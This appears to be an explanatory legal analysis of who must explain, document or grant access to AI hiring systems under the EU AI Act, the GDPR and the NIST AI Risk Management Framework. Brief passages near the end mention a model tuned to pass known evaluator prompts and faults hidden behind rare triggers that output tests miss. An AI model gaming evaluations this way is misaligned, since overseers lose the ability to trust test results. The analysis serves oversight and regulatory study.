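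Some hiring systems will be exempt from the high-risk duties even after December 2027. If a vendor puts a system on the market before then, the duties apply to its provider and deployers only after a significant change to its design. Copies sold later are also exempt, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. It is unclear from the regulation whether a new language model inside an old product counts as a significant change. If it does, the vendor in the hiring example could lose its exemption because of an update it didn't request.

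### What each link in the chain calls for

| Who informs whom | Duty | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Model company to vendor | Documentation (Article 53 and Annex XII) | A description |
| Model company to vendor | Written agreement on information and access (Article 25(4)) | Whatever the vendor needs to comply |
| Vendor to employer | Instructions for use (Article 13) | Scores and descriptions |
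| Employer to workers and applicants | Notice that it uses the system (Article 26) | A description |
| Some deployers to a regulator | Assessment of effects on fundamental rights (Article 27) | A description |
| Employer to rejected applicant | Explanation on request (Article 86) | A description, and possibly a reason |

### From the model company to the vendor

Article 53(1)(b) requires a company that provides a general-purpose model to document it for businesses that want to build on it, and to keep the documents up to date. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, part of a training course on AI and data protection law, reproduces the minimum contents from Annex XII:

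- the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, its acceptable-use policies and its licence
- its release date, methods of distribution and relevant software versions
- its architecture, number of parameters, and the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the technical means of integrating it, and how it interacts with other hardware and software
- the type and origin of the data for training, testing and validation, and how the company curated it

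Under Annex XII, the vendor should get basic facts that some companies keep from the public, such as a model's size and architecture, but the employer has no equivalent right.

Annex XII doesn't list test scores, but Article 53 requires enough documentation for the vendor to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, so a model company might include some scores. The vendor would still have to measure for itself how well the model screens job applications. The list also doesn't include an explanation of how the model reaches its answers, and the number of parameters wouldn't explain why it rejected a particular nurse.

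For high-risk products, Article 25(4) also requires the vendor and each company that supplies part of its system to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the vendor needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 regulation extended this duty to suppliers of AI models and made breaches punishable by fines. Companies that offer free and open-source tools are exempt, but those that offer open general-purpose models are not. It isn't obvious how a vendor that simply downloads a model's weights would get a written agreement, unless the licence counts as one.

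An agreement could cover test results, notice of updates or even white-box access, but Article 25(4) covers only what the vendor needs for compliance. High-risk systems have to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, so the vendor has a good case for a fixed version of the model or advance warning of changes. It has a weaker case for inspecting the weights, because it can measure accuracy without them.

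Trade secrets could also cause disputes. In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, Article 25(5) protects trade secrets in connection with paragraphs 2 and 3, but doesn't mention the written agreements in paragraph 4. This may be a drafting slip, since paragraph 3 doesn't require anyone to share information. The Commission may publish voluntary contract terms for some suppliers, which could help small vendors with little bargaining power.

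### From the vendor to the employer

Article 13(3) lists what the provider must include in the instructions for use. It requires accuracy figures, but its requirements for explanations are much looser.

| Information | When the Act requires it |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Always |
| Expected accuracy, the metrics behind it, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it | Always |
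| Known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Always |
| Measures for human oversight, including technical help with interpreting outputs | Always |
| The system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output | "Where applicable" |
| Information that helps the deployer interpret the output | "Where applicable" |
| Performance for particular people or groups | "When appropriate" |
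| Specifications for input data, or other relevant information about training and test data | "When appropriate" |

The vendor could probably meet the accuracy requirement with its 94% agreement rate, because the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and doesn't specify a metric or minimum score for hiring systems. The vendor would also have to describe the circumstances that could change the figure. If it had tested the system only on applications for office jobs, the instructions should warn an employer hiring nurses about that. The instructions would then be more useful than the dashboard, which shows the score without the warning.

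The duty to help with explanations is less clear because it applies only "where applicable". Moreira, Freitas and Novais point out in *Towards transparent AI* that this could mean "where technically possible" or "where the field or another law requires it", and they want legislators to clarify it. Under the first reading, a vendor might leave the item out on the grounds that nobody can fully explain a large language model.

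Even when the item applies, the vendor only has to describe what the system can do, for example that it displays the most important factors behind each rejection. The vendor doesn't have to provide evidence that those factors are the right ones, and SHAP can list the same factors for two models that would treat a new qualification differently. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes presenting each output with a card that states the explanation and its limitations. With such a card, an employer would at least know how far to trust the list.

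Article 13 can also be read more strictly. Its first paragraph requires every high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, without the qualifier "where applicable". A regulator could argue that a bare "reject" fails this test. The vendor might reply that a recruiter can interpret "reject" as a recommendation and use the known error rate to decide how much weight to give it. Article 14, on human oversight, gives the vendor some support because it takes account of the interpretation tools "available".

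On either reading, the vendor writes the instructions before the system has rejected anyone, so they can't contain the reason for a particular rejection. Moreira and colleagues leave open whether the instructions should at least include a general explanation of which factors the model uses and how much weight each one gets.

### What the employer has to do

Article 26 is mostly about using the system properly. The employer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. Any input data the employer controls must be relevant and sufficiently representative. If the employer has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the vendor and the authorities.

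The employer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and so must the vendor for logs it controls. These logs might let someone rerun a rejected application with one detail changed. But the Act specifies minimum contents only for the logs of certain biometric systems. It doesn't explicitly require a hiring system's logs to include the application or the model version, and an applicant could easily take more than six months to complain. Neither duty covers the model company's logs, because the model company is neither the provider nor a deployer of the hiring system.

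Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives. It must also tell people when a system in an Annex III area makes or helps make decisions about them. These people would include job applicants.

Article 50 requires notices in other situations, whether or not the system is high-risk. People must be told when they are dealing directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot, or when someone is using AI to recognise their emotions or sort them into biometric categories. Companies must also disclose deepfakes and put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Article 50 probably doesn't cover the screening system, because applicants never interact with it, but it would cover a chatbot that interviewed them.

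These notices don't explain an AI system's behaviour. An employer could truthfully write "we use AI to assess applications" whether the model counts years of experience or uses graduation year as a stand-in for age.

Some deployers also have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer with a hiring tool is exempt. The assessment covers how the deployer will use the system and how often, whom it could affect, the specific risks, and the plans for oversight and complaints. Deployers have to take the provider's instructions into account, so if the instructions leave out how the system performs for a particular group, the assessment may miss a problem that affects that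 group.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

An employer can take on a vendor's duties without meaning to. Under Article 25(1), a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use.
- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
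- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements) and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. An employer that adjusts the settings in the vendor's product therefore shouldn't count as making a substantial modification, but one that rewrites the vendor's prompt to add its own selection criteria might.

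The rule on changed purposes could apply to small employers that use general-purpose models for hiring. A firm that pastes resumes into an ordinary chatbot and asks it to rank applicants may well be turning it into a high-risk system. The firm would then have to declare the system's accuracy, write documentation, carry out the conformity assessment and register the system. Many firms that use a chatbot this way have probably never measured its accuracy.

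Under the 2026 regulation, the chatbot's original provider would normally have to hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. But this duty disappears if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use might be enough. The small firm would then have a provider's duties without that information.

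### Does Article 86 entitle people to reasons?

Article 86 of the Act comes closest to addressing the rejected applicant's question. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, an affected person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

The right covers the sensitive uses in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. It applies only if the deployer based its decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An applicant who suspects discrimination would have a good case that these conditions are met.

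Applicants probably can't rely on this right before December 2027. The EU didn't postpone Article 86 itself, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to hiring until December 2027.

Lawyers also disagree about how much a deployer has to explain. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* takes the narrow view that the deployer has to explain the AI's role and the contents of the decision, but not the logic behind it. Under this view, an employer could write, "Our screening system recommended rejection, and a recruiter confirmed it."

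*The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual for businesses that the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center wrote for an Austrian ministry, takes a much broader view of what an explanation should include. It lists the main reasons for the decision, the data about the person, the influence of each criterion and a rough account of how the algorithm works. The deployer should also say whether the AI's contribution was low, medium or high. On this view, the employer might have to write that the main reason was a missing licence, that a two-year gap in employment counted for less, and that the recruiter relied heavily on the system.

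*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, also reads the right as covering the logic and factors behind a decision, and asks the EU for guidelines. Moreira and colleagues take a middle position. They think a deployer has to identify the elements of the decision but not their specific values.

The main argument for the narrow view is the wording of Article 86. The EU's earlier data protection law entitles people to information about "the logic involved" in some automated decisions, but legislators chose different words here. The article also refers to the deployer's decision, which isn't the same as the system's output. If a recruiter rejected someone only because the system recommended it, that recommendation may be the main element of the decision.

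Supporters of the broad view, such as the Research Institute, argue that people need to be able to use an explanation to exercise their other rights, and the applicant can't do much with a letter that only confirms the system's recommendation. The broad view also makes better sense of the words "main elements of the decision", which would add little if an employer could just restate the outcome. On balance it seems more convincing, but a court could reasonably accept either view.

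Even a broad interpretation of "explanation" wouldn't guarantee that people learn the model's internal reason for its output. The Research Institute accepts that a complete explanation of a complex model is probably impossible, and asks for one that is as complete and understandable as the deployer can make it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) also argues for the broad interpretation, but finds the methods that generate explanations inadequate for credit scoring. An employer could therefore in good faith give reasons that had little to do with the model's calculation.

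Enforcement may be weak too. The Research Institute points out that the Act sets no direct fine for breaching Article 86, whereas an employer that fails to tell applicants it uses AI could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also sets no deadline for explanations, so the institute suggests following data protection law and answering within a month.

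### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Applicants may already have a stronger right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* describes a long dispute over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. Sceptics pointed out that the GDPR mentions such a right only in its recitals, the introductory text, which isn't binding.

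The EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled that dispute. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked about it, she was told that certain social and demographic data had been given "equal weighting". The information she received, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, yet the assessment had treated her as unable to pay that amount.

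An expert appointed by an Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to tell a woman it had scored what formula it used, what value she received for each factor and which ranges of data received the same value. To let her check these, the company would also have had to provide a list of other scores from the months before and after hers.

The EU Court of Justice ruled that a woman whose credit was scored had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A plausible account of how credit scoring usually works wouldn't meet this standard. Nor would a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. If the company thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must involve an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information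 on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025).

The Court also indicated that an explanation could cover how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. The employer can run this counterfactual test with only black-box access.

The rest of the ruling is harder to apply to a language model. Dun & Bradstreet could look up its own formula, but perhaps nobody knows the procedure a language model applied to a resume. Some legal scholars cited by Nannini argue that companies can't lawfully use systems they can't explain. A more lenient court might accept a general description of the system with the results of counterfactual tests. The ruling doesn't settle which view is right.

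This GDPR right is narrower than Article 86 in that it mainly concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. The GDPR's recitals give online recruitment "without any human intervention" as an example. The rule might still apply if the employer adds a recruiter who just clicks "confirm". In an earlier case, SCHUFA, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision when another company relied heavily on it.

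If a recruiter reviews each application, Article 86 may be the applicant's only route to an explanation. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, written before the Act's adoption, questioned what Article 86 would add if the GDPR already contained a right to an explanation. It could add a right to explanations of decisions that people make with substantial help from AI, and of decisions that don't use personal data. But under the narrow reading of Article 86, an employer could reduce what it has to explain by adding a human reviewer, which seems an odd result for a law meant to protect people.

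Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The Research Institute considers it unclear how this affects people who are also covered by the GDPR, and suggests that companies address both rights in one reply.

### What the rejected applicant could get

In the hiring example, both rights would be claims against the employer, which knows less about the model than the vendor or the model company. Article 13 entitles the employer only to general instructions, and the written agreement under Article 25(4) is between the vendor and its suppliers. The employer would therefore be wise to require the vendor, in their contract, to help with individual explanations.

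With the right logs and a pinned model version, the employer could give a fairly useful answer. It could rerun the application with and without a licence, report how often the system advanced each version, list the data the system received and describe what the recruiter did. The applicant would learn whether a licence would probably help, and could ask for the test records if they doubted the answer.

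These tests couldn't show whether the system had treated an employment gap as a sign of parenthood, and the Act doesn't clearly require the vendor or the model company to investigate that for the applicant.

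## Who may test or open up a model under the EU AI Act?

A rejected job applicant can ask the employer for an explanation, but has no right to examine the hiring system. The AI Act gives that power to approved private assessors, national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Most have to start with documents and tests, and some never get access to the model's weights.

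| Who examines | Deepest access the Act provides for | Main condition | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Its own product and records | None | Black-box for a model it rents |
| Notified body (an approved outside assessor) | The trained model and its parameters | All other reasonable means have failed | White-box |
| National market surveillance authority | Source code | Code is necessary, and other checks are exhausted or insufficient | Outside-the-box |
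| Equality body or similar authority | Documents, and tests that another authority organises | Its work requires them | Outside-the-box and black-box |
| AI Office, for general-purpose models | Weights, and the state of the system as it runs | Documents are insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk | White-box |
| Employer | The product's answers and instructions | None | Black-box |

The AI Office has been able to use its powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. The powers over high-risk systems will matter for hiring only from December 2027.

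### Most providers assess themselves

The provider of a high-risk system has to carry out a conformity assessment before selling it. The European Commission's *Article 43* page shows that for the sensitive uses in Annex III, providers do this without an outside body, unless the system is biometric. The hiring vendor would therefore assess its own product, as would a company that sells credit scoring.

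*Annex VI* sets out what the vendor has to check:

- Its quality management system, meaning its internal procedures for designing and testing products, meets the Act's requirements.
- Its technical documentation shows that the product complies.
- The way it developed the product, and its plan for monitoring the product after sale, match that documentation.

The vendor can do all of this by reading its own files. Annex VI requires no new tests, although the documentation must include the results of earlier ones.

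One reasonable argument for self-assessment, which the Act calls "internal control", is that the vendor knows its product better than an outsider would, and an authority can still check the vendor's work later. But a vendor that rents its language model can't look inside it, even though the product relies mostly on that model. In the hiring example, the vendor has only slightly more access to the model than the employer does.

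The vendor must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and the other Annex III uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

### What does "general logic" mean?

Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents. Much of the list would be useful to an auditor, including dated and signed test reports, test logs, accuracy for specific groups of people, and an account of why the chosen metrics suit the system. The provider also has to describe any pre-trained system it got from someone else and how it modified that system. The provider can't leave out the test results, as a US agency can when reporting to the federal inventory.

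Under Annex IV, the provider must also describe the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms. It has to explain its main design choices and assumptions, the goal it built the system to optimise, and why the various parameters are relevant.

This could fully explain every decision made by a formula with ten weighted factors, because the formula's design is also its calculation, which isn't true of a language model. The vendor might write that its system compares each resume with the job requirements and advances applicants who meet them. That would accurately describe the vendor's instructions, but the model might still be using graduation year as a stand-in for experience, and the vendor could write the document in good faith without knowing it. Nobody can go through a model's billions of parameters one by one to explain their relevance.

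The documentation is for authorities and notified bodies, so the employer and the applicant have no right to read it. Under the European Union's 2026 regulation, small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones called "small mid-caps", can supply it on a simplified form. The Commission must design that form. How much authorities can learn from it will depend on how many of the test records it still requires.

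### When a notified body gets involved

A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. Among the systems covered by Annex III, only biometric ones can currently involve a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, follows the assessment procedure in that product's law, which may also involve a notified body.

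The European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out how far a notified body can go:

1. **Documents.** It examines the technical documentation.
2. **Data.** Where its task requires this, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data.
3. **Tests.** It can ask the provider for more evidence or more tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it runs its own.
4. **The trained model.** It can make a reasoned request for access to the model and the relevant parameters, but only after all other reasonable means "have been exhausted and have proven to be insufficient".

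The notified body needs white-box access only for the last step, but it has substantial powers before then. It can refuse a certificate, and if the training data was the problem, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. After issuing a certificate, the notified body carries out periodic audits and can run further tests. The provider also has to tell it about any change that could affect compliance, notice that most customers of a rented model can't expect.

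A provider that rents its model would have trouble with the fourth step because it doesn't have the parameters. It would need the model company's help, and Annex VII doesn't mention that situation. The written agreement that Article 25(4) requires between them could include this help if the provider asked for it and the model company accepted.

### The missing standards

A *harmonised standard* is a technical standard that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has listed it in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The only standard for high-risk systems published by October 2026 covers quality management. It can help a vendor organise its procedures, but it does not explain how to measure accuracy or robustness.

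The delay affects who examines a system. A biometric provider may assess its own system only if it has applied in full either the relevant harmonised standards or the common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place. If neither exists by December 2027, biometric providers will need an outside assessment from a notified body. Hiring vendors will still assess themselves, but the lack of an agreed standard would make their assessments weaker.

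Notified bodies are waiting for guidance too. VDE, a German technical association, describes a draft standard, prEN 18285, that would give assessors a common set of phases, checkpoints and types of evidence.

### What national authorities can get

Market surveillance authorities are the national regulators that check products already on sale. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, the provider of a high-risk system has to give them full access to its documentation and to its training, validation and test data, as far as their work requires it. They can get the source code only if they make a reasoned request and meet two conditions:

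- They need the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements.
- Tests and audits based on the provider's data and documentation "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

The "or" makes this condition easier to meet than the one for notified bodies. An authority doesn't have to run all the available tests first if it can show why they would be insufficient.

The last step in Article 74 gives the authority more limited access, though. The hiring product's source code would probably include the vendor's instructions to the language model, any filters, and the software that turns the model's reply into "advance" or "reject". An authority could discover, for example, that a filter was discarding applications. But programmers don't normally call a model's weights source code. If the term excludes weights here too, even this last step is outside-the-box access.

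A regulator could argue for a broader reading of Article 74, because otherwise it would have less access than a notified body that had assessed the same system. The article doesn't settle this, but Annex VII explicitly mentions trained models and parameters, which suggests that the legislators would have named them in Article 74 if they had wanted to include them.

Authorities also have general powers under the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which Article 74 extends to AI. They can inspect without notice, and can obtain a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer it. The cover identity could be valuable with AI, because a provider that doesn't know who its examiners are can't give them a better model than its customers get.

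If the authority's questions are about the rented model, the vendor may not be able to answer them. Article 75(3), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets an authority ask the AI Office to enforce access to information about a general-purpose model if the authority has made all appropriate efforts to get it and can't finish its investigation without it. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply the relevant information. This is probably the most useful provision in the Act for investigating a product built on someone else's model, because it doesn't depend on the vendor's contract. But the AI Office decides what is relevant, and it isn't clear whether "information" could include the results of new tests on the weights.

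### Bodies that protect fundamental rights

An equality body that suspected the hiring system of discrimination could also see the documents. Article 77 gives national bodies that enforce fundamental rights access to information and documentation under the Act when they need it for their work. The 2026 regulation clarified that these bodies should ask the market surveillance authority, which must get the material from the provider or deployer if it doesn't already have it. The bodies keep any power under other laws to ask a company directly.

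This arrangement saves companies from dealing with several regulators about the same file. However, an equality body may have to wait for another authority with its own priorities, although the regulation requires that authority to act without undue delay.

When documents aren't enough to tell whether a system has infringed people's rights, Article 77 lets the equality body ask the market surveillance authority to organise tests. The 2026 regulation didn't change this. Tests for discrimination could work well with black-box access alone. An authority could submit pairs of resumes to the vendor's product, as Karvonen and Marks did with language models.

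### The AI Office and the model company

The model company has to keep its own technical documentation, which is more detailed than what it gives the vendor. *Annex XI* requires this documentation to cover the training methods, the main design choices, what the company designed the model to optimise for, the number of data points, the methods for detecting biases in the data, and the computing power used in training. The company has to give it to the AI Office on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so the AI Office doesn't automatically have a copy.

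Providers of models that pose a *systemic risk* have extra duties. Systemic risk is roughly the risk that the abilities of the most advanced models could cause serious harm across the EU. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, including by *adversarial testing*, where testers try to make a model misbehave. Their documentation must include the evaluation results and methods, and describe any fine-tuning. A fault that affected only one vendor's job applicants probably wouldn't count as a systemic risk.

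The Act doesn't require these providers to bring in outside testers, but a voluntary code does. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply with Article 55. According to the European Commission, the chapter concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Companies that sign it agree to have both their own staff and qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

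The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions from outside evaluation. A company can skip the evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. The second exemption depends partly on comparable benchmark results, which are a weak basis for it because D'Amour and colleagues found that models with nearly the same scores can behave very differently. This exemption is more defensible for a minor update to a model that outsiders have already examined.

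Under the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the AI Office can ask companies for the documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, since the AI Office can't judge compliance without reliable information about a model's abilities and training. A company that supplies incorrect or misleading information risks a fine.

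The AI Office can also evaluate the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can do this if the information it has collected isn't enough to assess whether the company complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. To investigate a systemic risk, it doesn't have to show that the documents were insufficient.

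Article 92 mentions access through an interface, "further appropriate technical means" and source code, which left some doubt about the weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) removed it. The access can include:

- the model's weights and source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while using the model
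- every level of access that the company's own employees have

This access goes much deeper than any the Act gives a national authority. It has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission must specify in advance what it wants and by when. The Commission can also make the company turn off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the company could find out which prompts the evaluators were using and prepare its model for them.

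The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It has to consider whether they have had contracts with the company or any other provider in at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert, but the regulation gives it no veto. METR's reviewers had to agree terms with Anthropic before looking at its records, whereas experts working for the Commission would have legal authority.

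The AI Office has these strong powers so that it can enforce the rules for general-purpose models and investigate systemic risks. It has no duty to find out why a vendor's product rejected somebody.

### When the AI Office supervises a product too

The AI Office also supervises some finished systems, and the 2026 regulation changed which ones. It now has exclusive responsibility for a system built on a general-purpose model if the model and the system come from the same company or corporate group. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and systems for critical infrastructure or the courts. The Office also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

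In the hiring example, the vendor and the model company are unrelated, so a national authority would supervise the product and the AI Office would supervise the model. If the model company started selling its own hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise both that tool and the model. In either case, the employer's national authority would still supervise the employer.

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office has the same powers as a national authority and several more. It can order a company to give access to its system and explain it, enter business premises in the EU, copy records, and question staff. It can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that refuses. An engineer asked why the system favours certain applicants would have to answer, but could truthfully say that nobody at the company knows.

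National authorities can ask the AI Office to look into one of these systems. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will act, and must give reasons if it won't.

### What the employer can do

The Act gives deployers no general right to inspect a model. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* uses the example of a hospital that builds a chatbot on a ready-made language model. The supplier is unlikely to give the hospital full access to the model, but the hospital is still responsible for the personal data it processes. The employer is in a similar position with its hiring system and would have to negotiate for anything more than the instructions for use.

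Anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the Act, including the rejected applicant, can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. A company that builds on a general-purpose model, as the vendor does, can also complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. A complaint could lead someone with more access to examine the system, but it doesn't entitle the person who complained to see the findings.

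### Should the internals come last?

Outside the AI Office's work on general-purpose models, the Act requires examiners to start with documents and outputs, and lets them go further only when those are not enough. One argument for this order is that it is proportionate. Anyone can find a breach such as a missing test report by reading the file, and a simple test will show a large difference between men's and women's results. An authority that started with the model's weights would need rare expertise and might still learn less. In AuditBench, the white-box tools found fewer of the planted behaviours than the best black-box prompts.

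The other argument for restricting access is secrecy. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* points out that a competitor that copied a company's pricing model could benefit from the company's business strategy and technical work at a fraction of the cost, and that a student who knew how a university's cheating detector worked might be able to evade it. The Act requires authorities to keep the information they receive confidential, but each additional person with access to a model adds to the risk of a leak. Documents can leak too, but this does less damage than a leak of the weights, which would let others run the model.

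The main objection to this order is that it works badly for faults that don't show in outputs. To get the source code or the trained model, an examiner has to show that other checks weren't enough. But if a fault appears only under a rare trigger, the tests will probably miss it and seem sufficient, so the examiner would have no obvious reason to ask for more.

An examiner could answer that output tests are sometimes insufficient from the start. For example, they can't distinguish the hiring model that penalises an employment gap itself from the one that infers parenthood from the gap, so running thousands of tests first would gain nothing. This argument seems sound under Article 74, where it is enough that other checks are insufficient. It is harder to make under Annex VII, which also requires the notified body to exhaust those checks.

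Even then, the examiner must need the access to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements. These cover matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight, and it is debatable whether they require a system to have acceptable reasons for each decision. The equality body has the clearest interest in whether the model penalises parents, but under Article 77 it can obtain only documents and tests.

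Starting with documents and outputs is a sensible default, because most investigations will probably need nothing else. A better rule would make access depend on the question. An authority checking an accuracy figure would have to start with tests, while one investigating a suspected trigger or a forbidden inference could ask for the internals straight away if it explained why outputs couldn't answer its question. Having to explain this would protect companies from requests made out of curiosity. For a rented model, the authority would also need a right to have someone test the weights at the model company, because the vendor doesn't have them.

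## What does the NIST AI Risk Management Framework ask of organisations that use outside models?

The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST published it in January 2023 for organisations of any size that build, buy or use AI. Unlike the EU AI Act, it gives nobody the power to inspect a model.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) groups the work of managing risk into four functions. The hypothetical employer could apply them to its hiring system like this:

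- **Govern:** set policies and decide who is responsible for the system.
- **Map:** work out what the system is for, whom it could harm and which outside components it depends on.
- **Measure:** test the system before using it, and keep testing it afterwards.
- **Manage:** decide what to do about the risks, including whether to stop using the system.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists the functions' 72 provisions, and a companion Playbook suggests ways to carry them out. NIST says organisations can choose the provisions that suit their needs and resources, rather than treating them as a checklist.

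### What happened, how and why

NIST distinguishes three properties that people often call "transparency":

| Property | Question it can answer | What the rejected applicant would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | What happened? | The system received the application and returned "reject" |
| Explainability | How did the system make the decision? | The mechanism that led to "reject" |
| Interpretability | Why did it make the decision, and what does that mean to the user? | The reason for the rejection, in terms the applicant can understand |

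An output score, such as the employer's 94% agreement rate, helps only with the first question.

The internal reason for a rejection falls mainly under explainability, which NIST defines as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation". NIST uses "why" more loosely, suggesting that organisations can often address poor interpretability by describing why a system made a particular recommendation. A vendor could do that by citing a missing licence, whether or not the licence had affected the model's calculation.

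NIST assumes that people perceive risk because they can't make sense of a system's output, which seems too narrow. If a model rejects someone because it infers from an employment gap that they have a child, the model harms them even if they find the output clear. A plausible but false explanation would make the harm harder to discover.

Elsewhere NIST is firmer and lists "accurate but opaque and uninterpretable systems" as undesirable. It also accepts that organisations may have to trade some accuracy for interpretability, and leaves that choice to them.

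### When the supplier measures something else

NIST warns that the company that develops a system may measure risk differently from the company that uses it, and may not disclose its methods. Suppose a hiring system screens 1,000 applicants, of whom recruiters would advance 100. The system rejects 50 of those 100 and advances 10 of the other 900. It disagrees with the recruiters 60 times, so the vendor can truthfully report 94% agreement. An employer short of nurses would care more that the system rejected half the applicants its recruiters wanted.

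The recruiters' verdicts are themselves a proxy for "hireability", which NIST's Playbook gives as an example of a concept that nobody can observe directly. The Playbook recommends documenting how developers turn such concepts into measurements. The employer could ask the vendor why it treated agreement with recruiters as a sign of a good decision.

The framework also lists opacity as an obstacle to measuring risk. A system can be opaque because it is hard to explain, poorly documented or inherently uncertain. NIST adds that being unable to measure a system's risk doesn't show that the risk is either high or low.

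SAFE-AI, a security report hosted on compliancehub.wiki (2025), predicts that most organisations will acquire language models from others because training new ones costs so much. It says they will have "little or no method" of determining the risks of running them.

### What the employer can do and what it has to request

The table applies the main provisions on outside AI to the employer, which has only black-box access to the vendor's product.

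| Provision | What NIST recommends | What the employer can do itself | What it has to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.6 | Keep an inventory of AI systems | Record the product, its purpose and the manager responsible | The name and version of the language model |
| Govern 6.1 | Have policies on risks from third parties | Set rules for buying and testing AI | Facts about the training data, algorithms and limitations |
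| Govern 6.2 | Plan for failures of high-risk outside systems | Have recruiters ready to take over | Prompt notice of a failure |
| Map 4 | Map the risks of all components, including outside ones | Read contracts, release notes and published tests | A list of components, and unpublished audit reports |
| Measure 1.3 | Involve independent assessors or internal experts who didn't build the system | Hire someone to test the product | White-box access for the assessor |
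| Measure 2.8 | Examine risks to transparency and accountability | Count complaints, and how often recruiters overrule the system | The suppliers' logs and records of changes |
| Measure 2.9 | Explain, validate and document the model, and interpret its output in context | Change a detail in an application and run it again | The model's design and training data, and evidence of its internal reasons |
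| Manage 3.1 | Monitor outside resources and control their risks | Repeat a fixed set of tests, and stop using the product if the results are unacceptable | Notice of updates |
| Manage 3.2 | Monitor pre-trained models used in development | Watch for changes in the product's verdicts | Tests of the model separate from the product |

The last provision concerns models that a developer takes from elsewhere and builds on, so it applies more directly to the vendor than to the employer.

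NIST recommends a fuller inventory than most public registers provide. NIST's *Govern*, the Playbook's chapter on the first function, suggests including system documentation, links to source code, incident response plans and the date each model was last refreshed. NIST's advice on Manage 3.2 also recommends identifying pre-trained models in the inventory, which the US government's own form doesn't request.

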